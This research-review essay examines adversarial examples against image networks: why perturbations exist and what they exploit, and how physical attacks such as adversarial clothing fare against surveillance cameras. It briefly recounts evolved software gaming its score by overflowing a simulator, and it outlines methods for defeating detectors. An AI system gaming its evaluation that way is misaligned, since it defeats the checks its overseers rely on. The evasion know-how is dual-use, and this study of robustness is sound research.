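When the boundary is flat, many different perturbations work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that if perturbations can be up to k times as long as the distance to the boundary, up to k² perpendicular directions lead to an error. They then tested real networks. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to length 5, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so most of the space between these directions also leads to errors. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, had only 15 such directions, about 2 of which also fooled a second network.

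A length of 5 is large for a 784-pixel digit, since it amounts to changing every pixel by 0.18. A tighter limit would lower the counts.

In *MoCo-EA*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether separate perturbations belong to one connected region. With white-box access, they ran a gradient attack twice on the same photograph from different random starts, then joined the two resulting perturbations with a curve. They tuned the curve's one adjustable middle point to keep the network wrong along the whole path. In 25 cases on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet, practically every point they tested on the curves fooled the network. They call this property mode connectivity.

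Straight lines between adversarial inputs did almost as well. On ImageNet, every point on these lines fooled the network when the limit was on the largest change or the Euclidean length, and 97.6% did when the limit was on the sum of all the changes. This would be expected if the boundary were flat, because a straight line between two points on the same side of a flat boundary never crosses it. The different perturbations that Zarzecki and Arabas kept finding for the same image are also consistent with a flat boundary.

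Kim and colleagues also drew curves and straight lines between a perturbation that fooled the model on one photograph and a perturbation that fooled it on another, then looked for points that worked on both. On ImageNet, about 99% of the points on the curves did, compared with 12% to 37% on the straight lines. They take this as evidence that the curved path matters, but two flat boundaries are a simpler explanation for their detailed figures. In one setting, 67% of the points on a straight line worked on the first photograph, 68% worked on the second and 35% worked on both. With two flat boundaries, the first two-thirds of the line could work on one photograph and the last two-thirds on the other, which would leave an overlap of about a third. The sample is also narrow, since all the photographs showed cats or dogs.

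Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They measured how many dimensions this set spreads across, with a quantity that equals the full number of dimensions when the spread is the same in every direction. The result was about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 of 150,528 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. By the same kind of measurement, real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions.

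Most of the images in these sets look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and found that the set for a string of random letters was as widely spread as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this widely spread comes close to every possible image, which would explain why errors are always nearby. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with a lower dimension had higher robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under any perturbation within the limit. The most robust network had a dimension of about 250. However, the method makes it hard to separate cause from effect. To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the result with high confidence. If images classified this confidently lie close to every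 starting point, the noise changes very little, and the samples keep its spread in all directions. A high dimension may therefore be a result of the closeness it is supposed to explain.

### Are adversarial inputs inevitable?

Some theorems suggest that no classifier could avoid having errors near its inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers images spread over a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so nearly every point is close to both halves. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compact a region of a given size can be, extends this to regions of any shape. If a class covers no more than half of the sphere, almost all of its points are therefore close to a point outside it.

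Ford and colleagues applied the version of this inequality for bell-curve noise. If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds for any network and any shape of boundary. For a given error rate, no boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the original photograph, so Ford and colleagues had to test the flat boundary separately.

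According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), many of the other theorems also start from a classifier that makes some ordinary mistakes, and assume that each class is concentrated like a high-dimensional bell curve. A smaller group applies even to the best possible classifier.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial inputs. These networks have learned nothing, so their vulnerability can't come from patterns in training data (the non-robust features that some researchers blame). The proof doesn't show that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

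The main objection to the inevitability theorems is that photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere or arranged in bell curves. Ford and colleagues point out that the proofs need a precise description of the data, so they usually deal with toy distributions. A theorem that covers every possible classifier also covers people, who aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. The assumptions therefore probably don't hold for photographs, at least at the perturbation limits researchers normally use.

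### When the search fails

Even when an error exists within the perturbation limit, the number of queries needed to find it depends on how far it is from the original input. On a flat boundary, an error ten times further away takes a hundred times as many queries. Targeted attacks are so much harder partly because the boundary with a chosen class is usually further away than the nearest boundary.

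Restricting which values the attacker can change has a similar effect, but only when the restriction is severe. In experiments by Godfrey and colleagues, attacks lost little effectiveness until the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

A search also fails when small changes have no effect on the score. Ford and colleagues examined a well-known digit classifier, trained on adversarial inputs, that had learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. This removes small changes to a pixel, so selection has no differences in score to rank. The classifier was still easy to fool in other ways. When random pixels changed drastically, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network.

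Sometimes adversarial inputs exist within the allowed limit on changes, but the search runs out of queries before finding one. Kim and colleagues gave a plain evolutionary search up to 1,000 generations of 30 candidates. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 93.3% of images when each value could change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, but on only 6.7% when the total change was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. Their gradient-assisted version succeeded on every image under both limits, so the images on which the plain search failed did have adversarial inputs within those limits.

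The Euclidean limit was about 3.5 times tighter than the limit of 8 steps per value, which allows a perturbation of length 1.7. On a flat boundary, a perturbation that much shorter takes about 12 times as many queries. The search averaged about 12,300 queries per image under the looser limit, so it would have needed roughly 150,000 under the Euclidean one, five times its budget.

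## Why the attacker cannot say what the perturbation exploits

A successful search leaves the attacker with a misclassified image and a log of queries and scores. An attacker who can't explain why the image works may not know one or more of three things: how the model computes its answer from its weights, which patterns in the image the answer depends on (such as a texture, an outline or a colour), and why training made the model depend on those patterns.

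The engineers who trained an image classifier have all its weights but may not know which patterns it uses. An outsider who has never seen the weights may notice that it labels anything with yellow and black stripes "school bus". Both may still not know whether the training pictures, the design of the network or chance caused it to use that pattern.

### What the log leaves out

The log from the four-pixel classifier shows that lowering pixel 1 and raising pixel 2 helped the attack. The log would be the same whether pixel 1 matters because it lies on a cat's ear, because the cats in the training set happened to sit on pale carpets, or because of an accident of training.

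With real images, the attacker may not even be able to tell from the log which changes helped. On CIFAR-10, each GenAttack mutation alters about 150 pixel values at once, and the attacker gets one score for the result. If the candidate survives, so do changes that did nothing or slightly hurt. The median attack also produced far fewer scores than an image has pixel values.

An attacker can learn more by undoing parts of the finished perturbation and resubmitting the image. If restoring the original pixels in one patch brings back the label "dog", that patch matters. But this only shows where the perturbation acts, and the patch may contain faint speckle that nobody has a name for.

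### A circuit that its maker could not explain

Engineers had this problem before anyone attacked deep image networks. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip that software can rewire, and each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's cells. Fitness was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The chip had no clock, and its cells' delays were about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

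To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed 32 cells, including some with no connecting path to the output. He suspected that these unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%.

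Thompson had the full design and could probe the chip, unlike a query-only attacker, but later measurements still left the central mechanism unexplained. The circuit became inactive within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it responded correctly to the pulse's length. A simulation and a copy built from separate chips both failed to reproduce this. One guess was that charge slowly built up somewhere in the chip. The analysis showed that every pulse reset the circuit, so even without fully understanding it, an engineer could conclude that it was very unlikely to drift gradually into failure.

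*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells Thompson's story as one of 32 anecdotes. It overstates one detail by saying that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved.

Most of their other cases turned out to have simple explanations. In one, a researcher evolved software for braking aircraft on a carrier, and it almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The software applied forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator, which recorded them as zero. In another, neural networks seemed to learn which objects were poisonous while ignoring most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so the networks only had to reverse their last result.

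The researchers found both tricks by examining the simulator and the networks, which were simple enough to understand; the scores hadn't revealed either one. These cases show that an evolved solution can sometimes be explained. We can't tell from the collection how often such an examination succeeds, because anecdotes with a satisfying explanation are probably more likely to be included.

### Patterns that predict the label

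A large image network is much harder to examine than an aircraft simulator, and researchers disagree about what adversarial perturbations exploit in it. In the most influential account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many perturbations change patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

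average of y × f(x) > 0

A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the correct label remains positive when an attacker applies the most damaging perturbation within the limit to every image. A non-robust feature correlates with the label on unperturbed images but loses that positive correlation under these perturbations.

Suppose a faint texture has a strength of +0.05 in every cat photograph and −0.05 in every dog photograph. The texture predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can shift its strength by 0.1 can reverse its sign. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over this texture.

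Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on images that looked mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a frog, then relabelled it "frog". They did the same to the rest of the training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
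|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because its wrong labels are fixed. When the target labels are random, the perturbations can carry a little information about robust features, which may help the new network. With fixed wrong labels, every image that looks like a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned the features people see would label real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target classes.

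In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that the data contributes to the problem along with the training method. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got a much weaker result. With perturbations limited to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs. The paper also found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

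The mislabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not what they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than oddities of the dataset. If this is right, researchers may eventually name more of them.

### Some perturbations are just bugs

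Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that contain almost no such patterns. He used one target network and ten others trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack pushed the target towards the wrong label and the other ten towards the correct one, so a pattern that all the networks had learned from the data would be of little use.

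The table compares his method with a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel value. The last column shows the results of repeating the mislabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
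| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Both attacks nearly always fooled the network they were made for. An attacker who saw only that network's answers would have no reason to suspect that one used patterns in the data and the other quirks of a single network.

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned what a person would see in them. It gave ordinary photographs the shifted label ("frog" for a dog, for example) 75.9% of the time.

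Nakkiran also produced a vulnerable network from data that, he says, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve it and be very robust. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through its 10,000 training images. But after it had learned to fit almost all of them, including the wrong labels, changing each pixel value by 0.01 fooled it on nearly every test image. In this case, the network became vulnerable because it had memorised the wrong labels.

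Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never claimed adversarial inputs can't be bugs. They claim that removing the bugs would still leave the useful non-robust features. They also point out that, as their account predicts, Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything about real photographs. The two sides mostly agree about the experiments, but how common each kind of perturbation is in practice remains an open question.

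Crawford and colleagues tried to measure whether a perturbation exploits a bug in the attacked network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more on the same data, with different random starting weights. They measured how far the perturbation moved the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the four networks also treat the image as having changed class, while a value near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network.

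A sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs at small perturbation limits, but most used features of the data at larger limits. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs well, and attacks on them needed much larger perturbations (about 32 steps per pixel value on CIFAR-10) to exploit data features. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a spectrum, so their measure doesn't sort every perturbation neatly.

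They also found a simpler clue by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the adversarial images, as they had done with ordinary images during training. Standard adversarial images kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. A query-only attacker could try the same test with a few extra queries, though the result depends on which alterations the target model's developers used in training.

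All of these experiments used gradient attacks, so the proportions could differ for evolved perturbations. The Perlin noise patterns that fooled several networks on most photographs must exploit a weakness that the networks share. An evolutionary search over individual pixels probably does not favor shared weaknesses over bugs, since exploiting either lowers the score.

### Features that share neurons

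Another account is based on how a network stores what it has learned. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons and the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom appear together. But when one feature becomes active, it slightly activates the features that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

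Suppose the feature for "bus" overlaps with 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 raises "bus" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5, without adding anything that looks like a bus. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with features in place of pixels. It would explain why perturbations look like noise, since the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "bus".

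*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability rose with superposition in small artificial networks, but drew no firm conclusion about how much this mattered in real ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studied small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and superposition.

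Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe neuron activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than that of an ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images from a strong gradient attack activated 351. Images from a weaker, one-step attack activated only 128, which fits the superposition account less well unless that attack mostly failed.

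Gorton and Lewis had no way to vary the amount of superposition in the ResNet18, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The effect depends on how complex the task is compared with the network's capacity. This counts against the simplest version of the account, which predicts a reduction every time.

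Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to pass evidence about many classes through a few neurons, and used the resulting overlaps to predict which perturbation would be most damaging. A gradient attack found perturbations very close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the main test networks computed only weighted sums. The predicted perturbation was therefore the gradient of the margin between two classes, which is roughly what a gradient attack would be expected to find.

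Their result on transfer is more informative. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in similar ways, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image networks with an artificially narrow layer near the end. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these measurements concern interference between classes in the final layer, not features recovered from deeper inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is the only cause.

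In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with non-robust features. The experiment used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2). At four levels of sparsity, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Without it, the network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

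The design of the experiment made the exact match likely. The perturbation limit was a tenth of the average input's length, which is roughly 1 for this data, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could overwhelm any weak feature, so the network lost very little by dropping them. Elimadi also notes that these networks reconstruct their inputs and don't classify anything, so the experiment still needs repeating on real image models.

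These accounts mostly explain different things, so more than one can be right. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and superposition is a way for a network to store them. A bug may be specific to one trained network. None of the accounts yet lets an attacker tell from a particular perturbed photograph what fooled the model.

### Reading an evolved image

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved pictures for each ImageNet class without starting from a photograph, using the network's confidence as the fitness. One version of the search changed pixels directly and mostly produced what looked like television static. The other evolved formulas that draw regular shapes and smooth patterns. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the formula-drawn pictures was about 88%, although people couldn't recognise most of them.

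Many pictures made some sense, though, once a person knew the label. The "school bus" had yellow and black stripes, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a pale background. Many pictures repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies, the network's confidence often fell, but usually only a little. The extra copies therefore added evidence for the class, and the network didn't seem to need the parts to form a whole object.

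An attacker with score feedback could do the same test, since it only involves editing the picture and submitting it again. The test works because people can describe a stripe or a row of stitches and remove one. The same kind of search produced the pictures made of static, but they contained nothing comparable to remove because the search had evolved pixels instead of formulas.

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced the effect of changing one pixel by comparing a network's activity on the original and altered images, layer by layer. The effect spread until it reached much of the image area in the deeper layers, and in places the difference was almost as large as the strongest original activity. Pixels near a vulnerable one also tended to be vulnerable. Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness belongs to receptive fields, the regions of the image that neurons respond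 to, and not to individual pixels.

This explains how such a small change can reach the final layer, but not why the label becomes "dog" rather than "frog". A convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so harmless changes spread too. The maps also don't show which feature the deeper neurons wrongly detected because of the pixel.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

If people could tell how a network would label an adversarial image, an attacker might be able to explain a perturbation by looking at it. Zhou and Firestone tested whether they can in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), with eight experiments on five sets of images. In one, people saw the evolved images and guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen, where the wrong label was picked at random from those of the other images. They were right about three-quarters of the time. They also did better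 than chance when choosing from 48 labels.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the original study's data and ran five more experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than that study suggested, and depended on the choice of images and alternative labels. For some ways of making adversarial images, they found no agreement.

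The design of the task explains part of this. Someone choosing between "school bus" and "stethoscope" for a picture of yellow stripes can get it right from the colour alone, without seeing a bus. With 48 labels, chance is about 2%, so people can score well above it and still be wrong most of the time. Zhou and Firestone's results show that some adversarial images contain clues people can use, but not that people see what the network sees.

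In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph, neither of which showed a cat, and asked which was more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This suggests that some of the patterns that change a network's answer also slightly influence people's judgments.

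The effect was far too weak to change what people thought the photograph showed. It also does little to explain what the perturbation exploits, because a person can feel that one picture is slightly more catlike without being able to point to what makes it so. But the result does weaken the idea that these patterns are completely alien to human vision.

### Starting from an explanation

In some attacks, by contrast, a researcher first discovers what a model relies on and then uses that knowledge to design an input. Goh and colleagues did this with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They looked at which images most strongly activated individual neurons and found that some neurons responded to a concept in several forms, including photographs, drawings and written words.

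"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found that some neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that a written word might stand in for the thing it names. In the paper's best-known example, CLIP identified an apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence. After a paper label reading "iPod" was attached to the apple, CLIP's answer changed to "iPod" with 99.7% confidence. The paper calls this a typographic attack.

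A person can explain this error by saying that the model treats the written word as evidence that the object is present. From that explanation, they can predict that other words will work on other objects, and they know to test the text's size and position. An attacker with an evolved speckle pattern has to try it on a second photograph to find out whether it works there, and can't say why if it fails.

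Goh and colleagues thought of the attack by studying the neurons, but someone with only query access could have thought of it too, by suspecting that the model reads text and trying a few words. So having only query access doesn't prevent an attacker from understanding what a model relies on. It helped to have a hypothesis that people could state in words, and a way to change only the thing it was about.

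Understanding one weakness doesn't explain the others. The typographic attack works because CLIP relies on written words, but knowing this doesn't explain CLIP's response to faint noise or why it learned to rely on words. One plausible reason for the reliance on words is that captions often repeat text that appears in the picture, but testing this would mean training the model on different data.

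### Where the opacity comes from

Some of the attacker's ignorance comes from the search, which changes many things at once, keeps useless changes along with useful ones, and stops as soon as the label is wrong. But replacing it with a gradient attack wouldn't solve the problem. Ilyas, Nakkiran, and Gorton and Lewis all had full access to their networks and learned a good deal about what kinds of weakness perturbations exploit, but they still couldn't translate an individual perturbation into a list of recognisable patterns. In the aircraft simulator, by contrast, an evolutionary search found an exploit that the researchers could explain because they could understand the system.

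More of the opacity therefore comes from the model. If a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that it can't also be meaningful to people. That may be too pessimistic, since a pattern without an everyday name can still have a useful description, such as "fine diagonal texture, common in frog photographs". For a pure bug, there may be no pattern in the data to describe, and the only explanation may be how this particular network's weights produce the error.

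The tools for giving such descriptions are still limited. Using a sparse autoencoder, Gorton and Lewis found that an attacked image activates nearly three times as many features as usual, but their count doesn't identify which of those features changed the label. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress particular features and check whether the correct label returned, then trace those features back to patterns in the image. Explaining why the network learned them would take further experiments with its training data.

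An attacker who wants an explanation can still make the search easier to interpret by varying stripes, shapes or written words instead of separate pixels. Each change can then be described, and removing the changes one at a time shows which are needed. However, such a search can miss errors that only a pattern that cannot be described would trigger.

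## What happens on working systems and in the physical world

In almost every attack described so far, the attacker chose the exact numbers that the model received. Even the tests on Google Cloud Vision and Tencent's face-verification service worked this way, because the attackers uploaded image files. Someone who wants to get past a street camera, however, controls only what is in front of the lens. The attacker usually doesn't know how the camera and its software turn the scene into numbers.

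A service may shrink, crop or recompress an uploaded picture before it reaches the model, and any of these changes can erase a faint perturbation. This may be one reason the evolutionary attack on faces needed much larger perturbations on Tencent's service than on a laboratory network. An attacker who queries the whole service gets answers that include the effects of this processing, while one who searches on a private copy of the model has to guess them.

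### From a file to a photograph

Surveillance software often uses an object detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence. The software discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. To hide someone, the attacker needs a pattern that brings the confidence of every "person" box around them below that threshold. A natural fitness function to minimize is the highest of those confidences.

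The perturbation limit also has to change. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and cameras adjust brightness and colour to the light, so a change of two or three steps on the 0-to-255 scale is unlikely to survive. Physical attacks usually allow changes of any strength but confine them to a shirt, a sticker or a car's bodywork. People can see the pattern, but the input is still adversarial because they would still recognise a person wearing the shirt when the model detects no one.

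Cameras capture less detail at a distance. Suppose a camera's view is 90 degrees wide and the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across. At 10 metres the frame covers a width of 20 metres, so a torso half a metre wide takes up 16 pixels, and at 50 metres it takes up about 3. A pattern of one-centimetre squares would blur together at either distance, however well it worked in a close-up.

Cloth folds, bodies turn, and arms cover part of a shirt. Two dyes that contrast strongly by day may appear as the same grey at night on a camera that uses infrared light.

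The usual remedy is to include these changes in the fitness function. Software draws each candidate pattern on a simulated person at several distances and angles, adds folds and blur, and averages the scores. This takes many more queries, since four distances, five angles and three kinds of light already require 60 for each candidate.

Averaging success over viewing angles can also hide a weakness. A pattern that always works on a camera in front of it but never on one to its side gets the same average as a pattern that works half the time from every angle.

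### Make-up and T-shirts

Evolutionary search for physical disguises is older than the research on deep networks. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey began CV Dazzle, a project to design make-up and hairstyles that stop software from finding a face, and he used a genetic algorithm in its early stages. Its target was the Viola–Jones detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as those covering the eyes and the cheeks below them. A region of the picture counts as a face only if it passes every stage in a long series of these comparisons, so a disguise only has to make the region fail one stage.

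The neural networks that later replaced the Viola–Jones detector learn their own patterns instead of using its fixed set of comparisons. Success against Viola–Jones is therefore weak evidence that the same make-up would work on a current camera.

A later project, the Adversarial T-shirt, measured how much less effective a pattern is on cloth than in software. Its design allowed for the way a shirt wrinkles as the wearer moves, but the success rate still fell by 16 or 17 percentage points, depending on the version of the results. Daily Dot reported success rates of 79% digitally and 63% physically. The final version of the paper, published in 2020, gives 74% and 57%.

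These percentages are shares of video frames. If a shirt hid its wearer in 63% of frames and the frames were independent, the wearer would have about a 1% chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is higher, but it can't exceed 63%. Some systems raise an alert after one detected frame, while others wait for several.

Tests of finished products are scarcer. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer wore shop-bought garments in front of a consumer Imou surveillance camera and easily avoided its AI detection. The same garments failed against a body-pose estimation model that the reviewer had trained with a free Google tool. The test was small and informal, but it shows why success on one camera can't support a claim about cameras in general.

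It also matters who takes part in the tests. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed tests of physical attacks and criticised their lack of diverse and representative participants. A shirt that hides a slim person walking upright may not hide someone who is larger or uses a wheelchair. If they rely on it at a protest, they may take a risk that researchers never measured for people like them. The review also warns that poor testing can contribute to discrimination, especially against vulnerable minorities.

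Live face recognition adds further difficulties because a person at an entrance moves, and the system can compare several views before deciding. Petrelli et al. (2026), who studied disguises against live systems, say that digital attacks don't capture the complexity of real use.

### noRecognition

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented a much larger search at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. His project, noRecognition, prints computer-generated patterns on clothing to stop camera software from detecting or recognising the wearer. A person watching the footage can still see the wearer. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the clothes by 4 September.

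Swearingen used more than one search method. *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, a preview by Price, a member of the conference's review board, describes a genetic algorithm that breeds the patterns. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a later stage that used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate patterns and improve them after each failed test.

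hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on an amateur-radio blog, adds that one group of computers follows gradients while another runs evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. This is the most detailed account of the method, but it is second-hand, so its details are best treated as leads. It also doesn't link particular results to particular methods. The project's successes therefore can't show how well evolutionary search would have done alone.

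As rawveg describes, Swearingen extracted models from camera hardware, so he didn't have to send his queries to somebody else's service. The models included the detector on Flock Safety cameras, which photograph passing cars and read their number plates. This detector is a version of YOLOv5, a widely used open-source design. A searcher with a model on their own computer can submit unlimited images, read confidences that the camera might never output, and potentially compute gradients, and the operator gets no record of any of this. This is much closer to white-box access than to query-only access.

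### What 31 million tests can show

Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen had been working on the project for about a year, so the tests averaged roughly one per second. Sending that many queries to a commercial service would have cost about $76,000 at the Clarifai price quoted earlier, and the service could have noticed them.

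The figure of 31.7 million tests measures effort, not how well the patterns work. We also can't tell from it how many patterns he tried. If each pattern had needed 60 views on each of 11 models, the tests would have covered only about 48,000 patterns.

According to TechSpot, Swearingen says the project has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tested. But he told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails on others, and that he is still searching for a single pattern that works on many at once. Someone walking through a city needs that single pattern, because they can't change shirts at every camera.

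Price says the tests use the same model architectures as products from the face-search company Clearview AI, the police body camera maker Axon and the data company Palantir. An architecture is a network's design without its trained weights, so two networks that share one can respond differently to a pattern if their developers trained them on different pictures. Success on a public model is therefore evidence that a pattern may also work on a company's product, but it doesn't test that product. Tests on the model from Flock's hardware are better evidence, but that model is only one part of the camera system.

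The 11 models also do different jobs. hamradio.my lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two networks that compare faces. A system may run these in sequence, finding a person, looking for a face inside the box drawn around that person, then comparing the face with a database. A failure at any stage then prevents a match. If the face detector searches the whole frame instead, it can still find the face when the person detector misses the person.

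Suppose a garment defeats the person detector 60% of the time, the face detector 30% of the time and the face comparison 20% of the time, and that these failures are independent. If the stages run in sequence, the wearer avoids identification about 78% of the time. If they are three separate systems that can each raise an alert, the wearer avoids all three only about 4% of the time. Predicting how well a pattern will work on a camera therefore requires knowing how the models are combined, as well as the pattern's success rate on each one.

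### Was it the pattern?

A garment can defeat a detector just by covering the body. A neck gaiter pulled up over the nose hides half of the face regardless of its pattern. According to hamradio.my, the project accounts for this by testing a plain black garment that covers the same area and subtracting its success rate from the patterned garment's.

According to hamradio.my, full-coverage garments prevented detection in 148 of 240 simulated tests (61.7%) on a detector taken from a real camera. But the post gives no result for the black garment in those tests. The pattern would have added about 52 percentage points if the black garment had worked in 24 tests, but only about 12 if it had worked in 120.

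Comparison with a black garment also can't show whether the search was necessary. Random stripes and Perlin noise often fool image classifiers, so an unoptimised busy pattern might have worked too. Testing random patterns with the same colours and size of detail would separate the effect of the search from the effect of wearing something busy.

hamradio.my also says that the project scores its patterns on people who weren't in the images used for the search. This matters a great deal after so many tests. Imagine 100,000 patterns that each really work half the time. If a researcher tests each one on the same 240 images and picks the winner, luck alone should give it a score of about 64%. Testing the winner on new people would bring its score back to about 50%. This protection disappears if the researcher keeps testing patterns on the new people and picks the best again.

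The post reports a success rate of 90% against an ordinary YOLOv5 and 61.7% against the model from camera hardware. If the two figures come from comparable patterns, results on public models overstate how well the attack works on the camera's model, even before the pattern is printed on a shirt.

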